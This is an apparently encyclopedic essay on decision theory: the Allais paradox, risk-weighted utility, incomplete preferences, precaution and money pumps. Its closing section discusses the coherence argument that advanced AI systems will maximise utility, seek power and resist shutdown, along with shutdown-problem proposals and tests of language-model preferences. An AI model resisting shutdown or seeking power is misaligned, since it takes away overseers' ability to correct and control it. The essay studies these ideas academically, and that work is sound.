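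The philosopher Francesco Guala instead accepts that any preferences can be made to fit expected utility theory, and treats the theory as a way of organising what we know about someone's beliefs and desires. This is consistent, but it means we can't use the theory to criticise anyone. Broome's answer still allows criticism, but it requires a judgment about which regrets are reasonable, which the axioms don't supply.

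### Weighing risk differently

For Buchak, winning nothing is equally bad in every lottery, and what varies is how much the chance of it matters. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013) she adds a risk function r to the usual probabilities and utilities. To value a lottery, start with the utility of its worst prize, which you are sure to get at least. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. For L₁ this gives

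u(0) + r(0.99) × [u(2400) − u(0)] + r(0.33) × [u(2500) − u(2400)].

If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person, r(p) is less than p, so improvements on the worst case count for less. If r(p) = p^1.2 and utility equals dollars, L₁ is worth about 2,398 and L₂ exactly 2,400, while L₃ is worth about 661 and L₄ about 658. She therefore chooses L₂ over L₁ and L₃ over L₄, as many people do.

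The chance of an extra $100 adds about 26 in both choices. Giving up one winning ticket subtracts about 29 when her chance of at least $2,400 falls from 1 to 0.99, but only about 23 when it falls from 0.34 to 0.33. The match depends on the right amount of caution. With an exponent of 1.1 she would take L₁, and with 1.4 she would take L₄.

Buchak also has a representation theorem, whose axioms are essentially Savage's with a weaker principle in place of the Sure Thing Principle. The theorem makes her theory a serious rival to expected utility theory rather than just a way to fit the data, although critics argue that people who violate Independence do badly over a series of choices.

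Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson (2024) raise a different objection to Buchak's theory. If you find two options equally good, you should presumably not mind letting a coin decide between them, but the theory allows you to mind. With the same r, our agent values an even chance of $0 or $100 at about $43.50, so she is indifferent between that gamble and $43.50 for sure. Yet she values a coin toss between the two at only about $41.50.

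Bottomley and Williamson prefer weighted linear utility theory, which gives each outcome a weight as well as a utility. A lottery's value is its average utility, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability times its weight. If winning nothing has twice the weight of the other outcomes, L₁ has a value of about 2,385, compared with 2,400 for L₂, and L₃ has a value of about 494, compared with 492 for L₄. These values also match the common choices, and the theory treats tossing a coin between two equally good options as no worse than choosing either one.

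Richard Bradley and Stefánsson keep Jeffrey's formula but apply it to more kinds of propositions. In a 2017 paper they add propositions about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently, so that winning nothing can be worse if another choice would have guaranteed a prize. In 2019 they add propositions about chances, so that one more percentage point of risk can matter more to someone who had none. Their approach is close to Broome's reply, but it explicitly represents the added regret or risk as a proposition that the agent can desire or dislike.

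These accounts give different explanations of why people choose L₂ and L₃, and a variation on the case can help decide between them. Suppose the prize goes to a stranger who will never hear of the draw, and you won't learn the result. If you still choose L₂ and L₃, anticipated feelings of regret can't be the reason, so Buchak's account or the one based on chances looks more plausible.

### Choosing with incomplete preferences

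The chooser in the Allais case knows what she prefers, but people often don't, either because their evidence supports no exact probability or because the goods are too different to compare easily. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, a 2025 paper on precaution, gives the example of comparing the value of saving an 80-year-old's life with that of saving a 10-year-old's. It adds that we may have no determinate preference in this case, rather than having one we don't know.

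A popular way to represent such an agent is with a set of pairs, each made up of a probability function and a utility function. Each pair is one way of completing her preferences, and she prefers one option to another only when it has higher expected utility under every pair. For the undecided dancer, some utility functions rank medicine above both dancing jobs and others rank it below both, but all of them rank the better-paid dancing job above the other.

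It is less clear what a farmer should choose if she can say only that the chance of a wet summer is between 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose her utilities are as follows.

| Crop | Wet | Dry | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Sorghum | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Potatoes | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Turnips | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

EU non-dominance rules out an option if another option does at least as well on every pair and better on at least one. It rules out turnips, because potatoes always do better. The other three crops remain permissible, since potatoes do better than rice if a wet summer is unlikely and better than sorghum if it is likely.

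Isaac Levi's rule allows an option only if it is best on at least one pair. Rice is best when the chance of a wet summer is 0.5 or more, and sorghum when it is 0.5 or less. Potatoes are never best, so his rule excludes them.

Maxmin picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Here that is potatoes, the crop that Levi's rule excludes.

Steele and Stefánsson write that EU non-dominance and Levi's rule ordinarily agree if the set of pairs is closed and convex, which roughly means that it includes its endpoints and has no gaps. The farmer's set meets that condition, but the two rules still disagree. They agree once she can also mix her options. If she tosses a coin to choose between rice and sorghum, her expected utility is 5 whatever the chance of rain. That is always higher than the expected utility of potatoes, so all three rules reject potatoes.

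Steele and Stefánsson think Maxmin is arguably much too cautious, because it considers only the worst case. The α-Maxmin rule takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected utilities. Under this rule, without the coin, the farmer would plant potatoes only if she gave the lowest more than two thirds of the weight. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin would first drop the probabilities in which she has too little confidence. If only probabilities from 0.45 to 0.6 remained, rice would have the highest minimum expected utility, 4.5, and Maxmin would recommend it. But she would also need a measure of confidence, and it is not obvious where she would get one.

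Even EU non-dominance is open to dispute. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) concerns a case like one in which a coin toss decides which of two envelopes holds the dancer's contract and which holds the doctor's, and someone then clips $10 to the left envelope. Each envelope is equally likely to hold either job, so every utility function favours the left one. But however the coin fell, the undecided person is choosing between one career plus $10 and the other career, and she has no preference between them. If she reasons from what the envelopes might contain, she may leave the $10 behind. Both ways of reasoning look sound, which is a problem for anyone who thinks that gaps in preference are harmless.

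### Small chances of disaster

Continuity has a simpler counterexample. Many people say they would not accept a chance of death, however small, in return for otherwise getting $10. If they mean it, and would like to have the $10, they violate Continuity. They prefer the gamble to staying as they are if the probability of death is zero, and disprefer it if the probability is any higher, so no probability makes the two options equally good.

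The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street, at a small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. They may not be thinking about the traffic, so this doesn't prove that rationality requires Continuity. But most will keep crossing streets after someone points out the risk, which suggests that they misjudged their own preferences when they first answered.

Infinite values would also violate the axiom. Buchak's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Pascal's Wager, the argument that you should bet on God's existence if you give it any probability at all, because eternal life with God is infinitely valuable. If it is, no finite good could be exactly as good as a gamble on eternal life. Broome denies that earthly disasters could be infinitely bad, because we are a finite species on a finite planet.

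Absolute moral prohibitions are harder to dismiss. Expected utility theory can accommodate much of morality, because a utility function need not be selfish and an outcome can include how it came about. If you think lying is wrong, we can include "and I lied" in every outcome of a lie, and count your own lies as worse than other people's. But suppose you think you must never kill an innocent person, whatever is at stake. To represent this, we could rank options first by whether they involve killing an innocent person, and consider anything else only to break ties. However, many acts, such as driving to work, carry some chance of killing an innocent person. If even the smallest difference in that chance outranks everything else, the prohibition will determine almost everything you do. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that the fault may lie with the moral theories, which need an account of risk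 in any case.

### The precautionary principle

Governments face the same difficulty when they want to prioritise avoiding catastrophe. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 United Nations statement, holds that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This is one version of the precautionary principle, and it is too vague to settle many decisions. Katie Steele has suggested reading the principle as advice on how to set up a decision problem, such as looking carefully for all the options. A government could follow that advice and then maximise expected utility.

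Others want a rule for making the choice, but Martin Peterson and Stefánsson have argued that such rules lead to contradictory judgments. A regulator following one might find each of a hundred chemicals safe enough to allow but the whole set too dangerous, even if the chemicals don't interact.

In 2021, Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches answered the charge of incoherence with a lexical rule, which uses a second criterion only when options tie on the first. One utility function assigns −1 to catastrophic outcomes and 0 to all others, and another covers ordinary costs and benefits. Under this rule, you choose the option with the lower probability of catastrophe, and consider ordinary expected utility only if those probabilities are equal. A policy with a 0.0009 chance of catastrophe therefore beats one with a 0.001 chance, even if the second policy would make everyone rich.

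The rule satisfies every axiom except Continuity. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on sequential decision problems, proves a matching representation theorem. The theorem assumes one unsafe outcome and requires Continuity only among lotteries over the safe ones. Preferences that meet its conditions rank lotteries first by the probability of safety, with ties broken by expected utility given safety.

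Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, considers catastrophes that are a matter of degree. A government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic has determined that x patients in intensive care would be a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most x − 1, and it judges the economic gain worth that risk. Then a maverick whom nobody much trusts predicts x, just one more patient. Because he might be right, there is now some chance of catastrophe, and no economic gain, however large, can justify staying open.

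A defender could say that x − 1 is the number of patients the hospitals can treat. But exceeding that limit by one leaves one person without care, which is tragic for them but hardly enough to outweigh every possible benefit to everyone else.

The natural response is to make the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. Suppose 1,000 patients are clearly not a catastrophe and 2,000 clearly are, and imagine a series of policies from 1,000 to 2,000 patients, each adding one patient and a large enough economic gain. The government should prefer each policy to the one before it. But it should also prefer the first policy to the last, however large the gain, so its preferences form a cycle. It could say instead that somewhere in the middle it is unclear which of two neighbouring policies to choose. If it may then choose either, its choices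 can still form a cycle, and if it may choose neither, it is unable to act.

Human extinction looks more like a yes-or-no matter, but its probability comes in degrees. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. Stefánsson thinks they were almost certainly wrong, but that nobody could be entirely certain of it. Under the lexical rule, any increase in the probability of extinction was enough reason to cancel the experiment. We could ignore probabilities below some cutoff, but one more professor's dissent might then raise the probability just above it, and a vague cutoff brings back the circle.

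Daniel Steel, Bartha and DesRoches replied in 2025 to the charge that their rule is too sensitive to trivial differences. They had already argued that when probabilities and utilities are too uncertain to calculate with, the lexical rule may lead to better decisions than trying to maximise expected utility. Stefánsson largely grants this practical defence. He also allows that the rule may describe precautionary reasoning accurately, in which case the difficulties lie in the precautionary principle itself. But the practical defence is a weak argument against Continuity, because a rule of thumb can be useful by approximating what expected utility theory would recommend if we had better information.

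### Unawareness

All these cases assume that the agent knows what might happen. Savage's theory starts from a complete list of states and outcomes, but a person can list only the possibilities she has thought of. We could instead list everything logically possible, or everything an economist modelling her recognises, but then the theory would no longer describe her own reasoning. Every existing theory of choice has this problem, so it doesn't favour Buchak's theory or the lexical rule over expected utility theory.

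When someone thinks of a new possibility, she has to revise her probabilities. The standard rule, conditionalisation, covers only learning that something she had already considered is true. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø propose Reverse Bayesianism, which keeps the ratios between the old probabilities fixed. Suppose a doctor gives one diagnosis a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, then hears of a third disease, to which she gives 0.2. The first two fall to 0.48 and 0.32, still in the ratio of three to two.

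Steele and Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality does not generally require the relative likelihoods of old possibilities to stay the same when someone becomes aware of a new one, because the new possibility can bear on them. Suppose a detective thinks the butler is three times as likely as the gardener to be the thief, because only the butler had a key to the front door. Then she realises that the thief could have used the cellar door, which nobody locks. The key now matters much less, so she should bring the two probabilities closer together.

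A defender of Reverse Bayesianism can reply that "the butler came through the front door" is still three times as likely as "the gardener came through the front door". But the detective had never distinguished the doors, and her old opinion was about who did it. The rule gives different answers depending on which description we take to be the old possibility, so keeping her old ratios doesn't determine her new probabilities.

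A person may also suspect that she has missed something without knowing what. Simon Grant and John Quiggin suggest that she can judge how likely this is from how often the world has surprised her before. Chloé de Canson argues that she should always give it some positive probability. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a "residual state" to the list of states, for whatever the agent has left out, and gives it a weight. Suppose a new pesticide beats the old one by 10 on the weighted total for the listed states, but would be at least 200 worse in the residual state. If the residual state has a weight of 0.1, it counts for at least 20 against the new pesticide, so the regulator should keep the old one. With a weight of 0.01, it might count for only 2, and the new pesticide would still come out ahead.

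This gives a basis for precaution without violating Continuity, but someone has to supply the 200 and the 0.1. Steele and Stefánsson think these judgments may differ only in degree from our judgments about listed possibilities, since we often understand the listed ones poorly too.

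## Choices over time, money pumps and predictions about AI systems

Savage's and Jeffrey's theories, like those of most of their critics, concern a single choice. But many decisions come in sequences, and the car buyer escaped the dealer's money pump only by thinking ahead to the next offer. In the last part of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether sequences of choices give new reasons to accept or reject expected utility theory.

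### Ulysses and the sirens

Ulysses has to sail past an island where sirens sing so sweetly that he will want to stay forever. He can order his crew to tie him to the mast and get home with some humiliation. Or he can sail free and choose at the island whether to stay or go home with his dignity intact. He now likes the dignified return best and staying on the island least, but he knows that the song will change his preferences.

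A naive chooser assumes that he can follow any path, so he sets off on the one he now likes best. A naive Ulysses sails past the island untied, hears the sirens' song and stays there for the rest of his life. A sophisticated chooser works backwards. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts what he will want when he hears the song, rules out the path he knows he won't follow, and asks to be tied to the mast. A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it, even if he would later prefer to do something else.

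Defenders of resolute choice usually have in mind people whose values stay the same but whose preferences violate Independence. Ulysses is a different case, because the Sirens' song changes what he values.

### Hammond's argument

The cautious agent from the Allais case, who weighs a probability p as p^1.2, is such a person. Suppose tickets 35–100 pay her $2,400 whatever she does. If she draws one of tickets 1–34, she learns that her ticket is in this range and can then take $2,400 or a gamble that pays $2,500 unless she holds ticket 1.

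Before the draw, planning to take the safe money amounts to choosing L₂, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing L₁. She values L₁ at about $2 less than L₂, so she plans to take the safe money. But once she knows that her ticket is among the first 34, the gamble offers a 33/34 chance of $2,500, which she values at about $2,412. She now wants to gamble, although her attitude to risk hasn't changed.

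If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and will pay someone $1 in advance to remove her later choice. She ends up with $2,399, when she could have had $2,400 for certain by keeping her dollar and then turning down the gamble.

An expected utility maximiser never has this problem. By Independence, the prizes on the other 66 tickets don't affect whether she should gamble, so her answer is the same before and after the draw. Peter Hammond turned this into a general argument in papers from 1976 to 1988. He assumed sophisticated choice and showed that only an agent who maximises expected utility and updates her beliefs by conditionalisation can always carry out the plan she judged best at the start.

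Edward McClennen and Mark Machina reject the assumption of sophisticated choice. A resolute agent can plan to play safe, keep her dollar, and take the $2,400 because that was the plan. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense. If a preference is a judgment about which option is better all things considered, she is choosing the option she considers worse. If she cares about keeping to her plans, the descriptions of the outcomes should include that, and then she isn't acting against her preferences. If she cannot abandon the plan, she no longer has a choice to make. Still, the resolute agent ends up a dollar richer than the sophisticated one, whichever ticket she draws.

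Critics have also questioned Hammond's test. Teddy Seidenfeld proposes a subtler one. Theories that give up only Independence fail it, while those that give up Completeness or Transitivity pass. Hammond and others dispute Seidenfeld's proposal, but if he is right, sequential choice is a greater threat to Buchak's theory than to people with gaps in their preferences.

### Paying to avoid free evidence

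Our cautious agent would also pay to remain ignorant. Suppose she must choose between L₁ and L₂, and can first find out for free whether her ticket is among the first 34. If it is, she will gamble, so looking is in effect choosing L₁. She would pay up to about $2 to choose L₂ without looking.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser who updates by conditionalisation never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before she chooses. If some possible finding would change her choice for the better, she expects to gain. The walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain gets a utility of 5 by taking her umbrella. If she can first check a perfectly reliable forecast, she will take the umbrella only if it predicts rain, and her expected utility rises to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. A useless forecast would leave her with 5, since she could ignore it and take the umbrella.

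Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) and Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele (2016) examined agents who depart from expected utility theory and may pay to avoid free evidence. Buchak accepts this consequence. She distinguishes what is rational for forming beliefs from what is rational for getting what you want, and thinks gathering evidence can be good for the first and bad for the second. People who think the point of beliefs is to guide action will find that distinction hard to accept.

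### The coherence argument

Writers on AI safety have turned arguments about how rational agents should choose into a prediction about how advanced AI systems will behave. Steve Omohundro made an early version of the prediction in 2007 and 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in essays such as *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.
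2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Many of these writers add that such systems would probably seek power and resources and resist being shut down, which is why the argument matters for AI safety.

Yudkowsky supports the first premise with a family of theorems, which he compares to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". The argument for the second is that developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and a competent system doesn't throw away things it values.

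Philosophers who use money pumps, such as Gustafsson, want to show that rational agents *should* satisfy the axioms. Someone who violates them is irrational, but her violation doesn't refute the theory. The AI argument also depends on the claim that advanced systems *will* satisfy them. If a system can avoid dominated strategies in a way that a philosopher would call irrational, the prediction fails even if the philosopher is right about rationality.

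Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem establishes the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to expected utility, and none is about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky also cites, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from avoiding losses alone, and in Thornley's view overlooked Completeness and Continuity.

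Gustafsson's book offers money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. But these arguments rest on substantive assumptions about how agents choose, and the ones for Transitivity, Independence and Continuity also assume Completeness. Much therefore depends on whether a money pump can exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences.

### A money pump for Completeness

Ruth Chang suggested the basic money pump in 1997. An agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has no preference between B and either of them. Our undecided dancer fits this description if A is the better-paid dancing job, A− is the ordinary one, and B is the job as a doctor.

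1. She has A, and someone offers her B for it. She has no preference between them, so she may accept.
2. He then offers her A− for B. She has no preference here either, so she may accept again.

If she accepts both offers, she has A− when she could have kept A, and she knew about both in advance. But her preferences don't require her to accept either one.

The agent stays safe if she follows Thornley's proposed policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down A at the first step, and A− is worse than A, so she keeps B at the second step.

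The policy also never makes her act against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can reason backwards. Suppose she has turned down X, and the policy now forbids Y, which is worse than X, and leaves her with Z, which she likes even less than Y. Then everything she can now get is worse than X. She could have foreseen this and would have taken X, so this situation wouldn't arise. Steele and Stefánsson's objection to resolute choice therefore doesn't apply here, because she never picks what she considers the worse option, even though she lets an earlier choice guide a later one.

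John Wentworth's simpler policy of trading only for something you strictly prefer also defeats Chang's pump, but it fails in other cases. If the dancer has A and must accept B before anyone will offer her an improved version of A, she refuses B and misses the improvement.

Gustafsson would say that Thornley's policy gives weight to something irrelevant, because he holds that what you may rationally choose depends only on what you can still get. If A had never been available, taking A− over B would be fine, so it must be fine now, and the mistake must have been to give up A. He uses this to build a stronger pump, in which the agent's own preferences drive her to a loss. Thornley answers that a principle of rationality is not enough to support the prediction about AI, which also requires that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they have turned down. He sees little reason to expect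 that of a system that can remember those options and benefits from doing so. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites work by Petersen that develops the same idea into a formal rule protecting agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

Thornley's post drew many replies. Some readers objected mainly to its title, since von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is surely a theorem about coherence in some sense. Thornley doesn't mind what people call the result, as long as they don't use it to support the first premise.

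A more substantial reply is that an agent who follows the policy will come to look as if its preferences were complete. Each option it turns down restricts what it may choose later, so after enough choices an observer might find no gaps in its preferences. Thornley concedes that this could happen after a wide enough variety of decisions, but says it might take a very long time or never happen.

Another reader found a flaw in the policy itself. Suppose you turn down $50 for a lottery ticket, the ticket loses, and someone then offers you $40 for it. The policy forbids you to accept, because $40 is worse than the $50 you turned down. Thornley therefore restricted the policy to cases in which the agent has not learned the outcome of any gamble in the meantime.

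Others doubted that an advanced system would have gaps in its preferences, since it could think about A and B until it reached a view. Thinking may close many gaps, but some of people's gaps remain even after they have thought about them.

Katja Grace defends a weaker claim, that coherence arguments imply some pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Grace argues that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will do worse by its own standards in at least some situations, though these may never arise. Thornley rejects even this as a general claim, because an agent with gaps can follow the policy. Still, an agent with gaps that doesn't follow the policy can lose out, so it is under some pressure to change. But the argument doesn't establish that it will fill its gaps instead of adopting the policy.

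Thornley has also proposed giving AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon 2025) combines incomplete preferences with a lexical rule that puts shutdown instructions before everything else. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance.

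### Continuity, costs and empty predictions

Adam Bales, whom *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites on the drawbacks of coherence, is more willing than Thornley to grant that a money pump for Completeness exists. But he argues that nobody has found one for Continuity that leads to a certain loss. The closest case is an agent who will pay a penny to avoid a risk of disaster, whether the risk is one in ten or one in a billion. That may be a poor use of a penny, but she avoids a risk in return. A system that follows the lexical rule for catastrophes could therefore violate Continuity without ever pursuing a dominated strategy.

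Bales also doubts that making a system immune to money pumps is worth the trouble. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. For example, Alice and Bob may outvote Carol to choose X over Y, Bob and Carol may outvote Alice to choose Y over Z, and Carol and Alice may outvote Bob to choose Z over X. Yet boards keep voting this way despite fierce competition, presumably because few people can exploit the cycles. Fraudsters and better-informed traders can take money even from people whose preferences are coherent, so developers might do better to teach a system about finance. A system that describes the world in much detail also couldn't do all the computation needed to maximise expected utility exactly. Bales concludes that competition may make AI systems approximately coherent, especially in situations they often meet, but probably not fully coherent.

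He also objects that we can't predict anything from the conclusion alone. As with the redescribed outcomes in the Allais case, we can always find a utility function that fits what a system does. To predict that a system will seek power, we need to know something about its preferences, which the axioms don't supply.

### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, satisfy the axioms. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose one outcome from each of many pairs, drawn from a list of 500 outcomes that included receiving a pet parrot. They varied the order of the options, repeated the questions, and fitted a utility function to the answers.

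To test Completeness, Mazeika and colleagues measured how consistently a model favoured one option of a pair, and found that larger models were more decisive. This is weak evidence, because indifference is compatible with Completeness, and the models had to answer "A" or "B" and so couldn't report a gap in their preferences. The evidence for Transitivity is stronger, since fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle in the largest models. They also asked about lotteries, which tests the expected utility formula itself rather than any one axiom. In more capable models, the utility that a model's choices gave to a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes.

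The dancer's pay rise suggests a harder test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most attractive, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each. A model should choose each version at least as often as the less attractive one before it. Across 16 model configurations, this held for all seven versions in only 59.5 percent of cases on average. The rate ranged from 10.1 percent for a base model, which had only been through pre-training, to 80.1 percent for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on.

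Ajayi and colleagues interpret the failures as violations of Transitivity. When they asked models to compare two versions of the same outcome directly, the models picked the better one about 97 percent of the time, so confusion about which version was better can't explain much of the failure. But one different answer out of twenty can be enough to fail the test. A model with a preference gap between two statements might also fail because it chooses between them arbitrarily, and that model would be violating Completeness.

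The coherence argument is about systems more capable than these, so the trend with capability matters more than the average. The two studies found different trends. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3 to 58.6 percent but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested Transitivity in seven fairly small models with downloadable weights. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city was larger, and which isotope had the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking and makes only random errors, then when it picks A over B 70 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time. This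 condition is stronger than the Transitivity axiom. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models violated it more than a single ranking with random errors could explain. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues could often predict new answers better by assuming that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. Such a model would be like the company board, whose members' consistent rankings combine into a cycle. Some of the inconsistency is about facts rather than values, though. The best fit for one model's answers about city populations included one ranking with Denver third and another with Denver 41st.

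Even a perfectly consistent set of answers might have no influence on anything else a model does. None of the axioms concerns this question, which Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They worked out which outcomes each of seven models preferred, and could predict about 94 percent of the models' further choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would bring about a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake favoured the work done for a preferred outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

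The models had room to improve, since urging them to do well raised the quality of their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. On the view that a preference is a judgment that explains choices, this is a reason to doubt that the models' answers reveal preferences in the full sense. But Zhou and Ackerman measured only the quality of writing, and a model might still act on its stated preferences when it can choose between outcomes directly.
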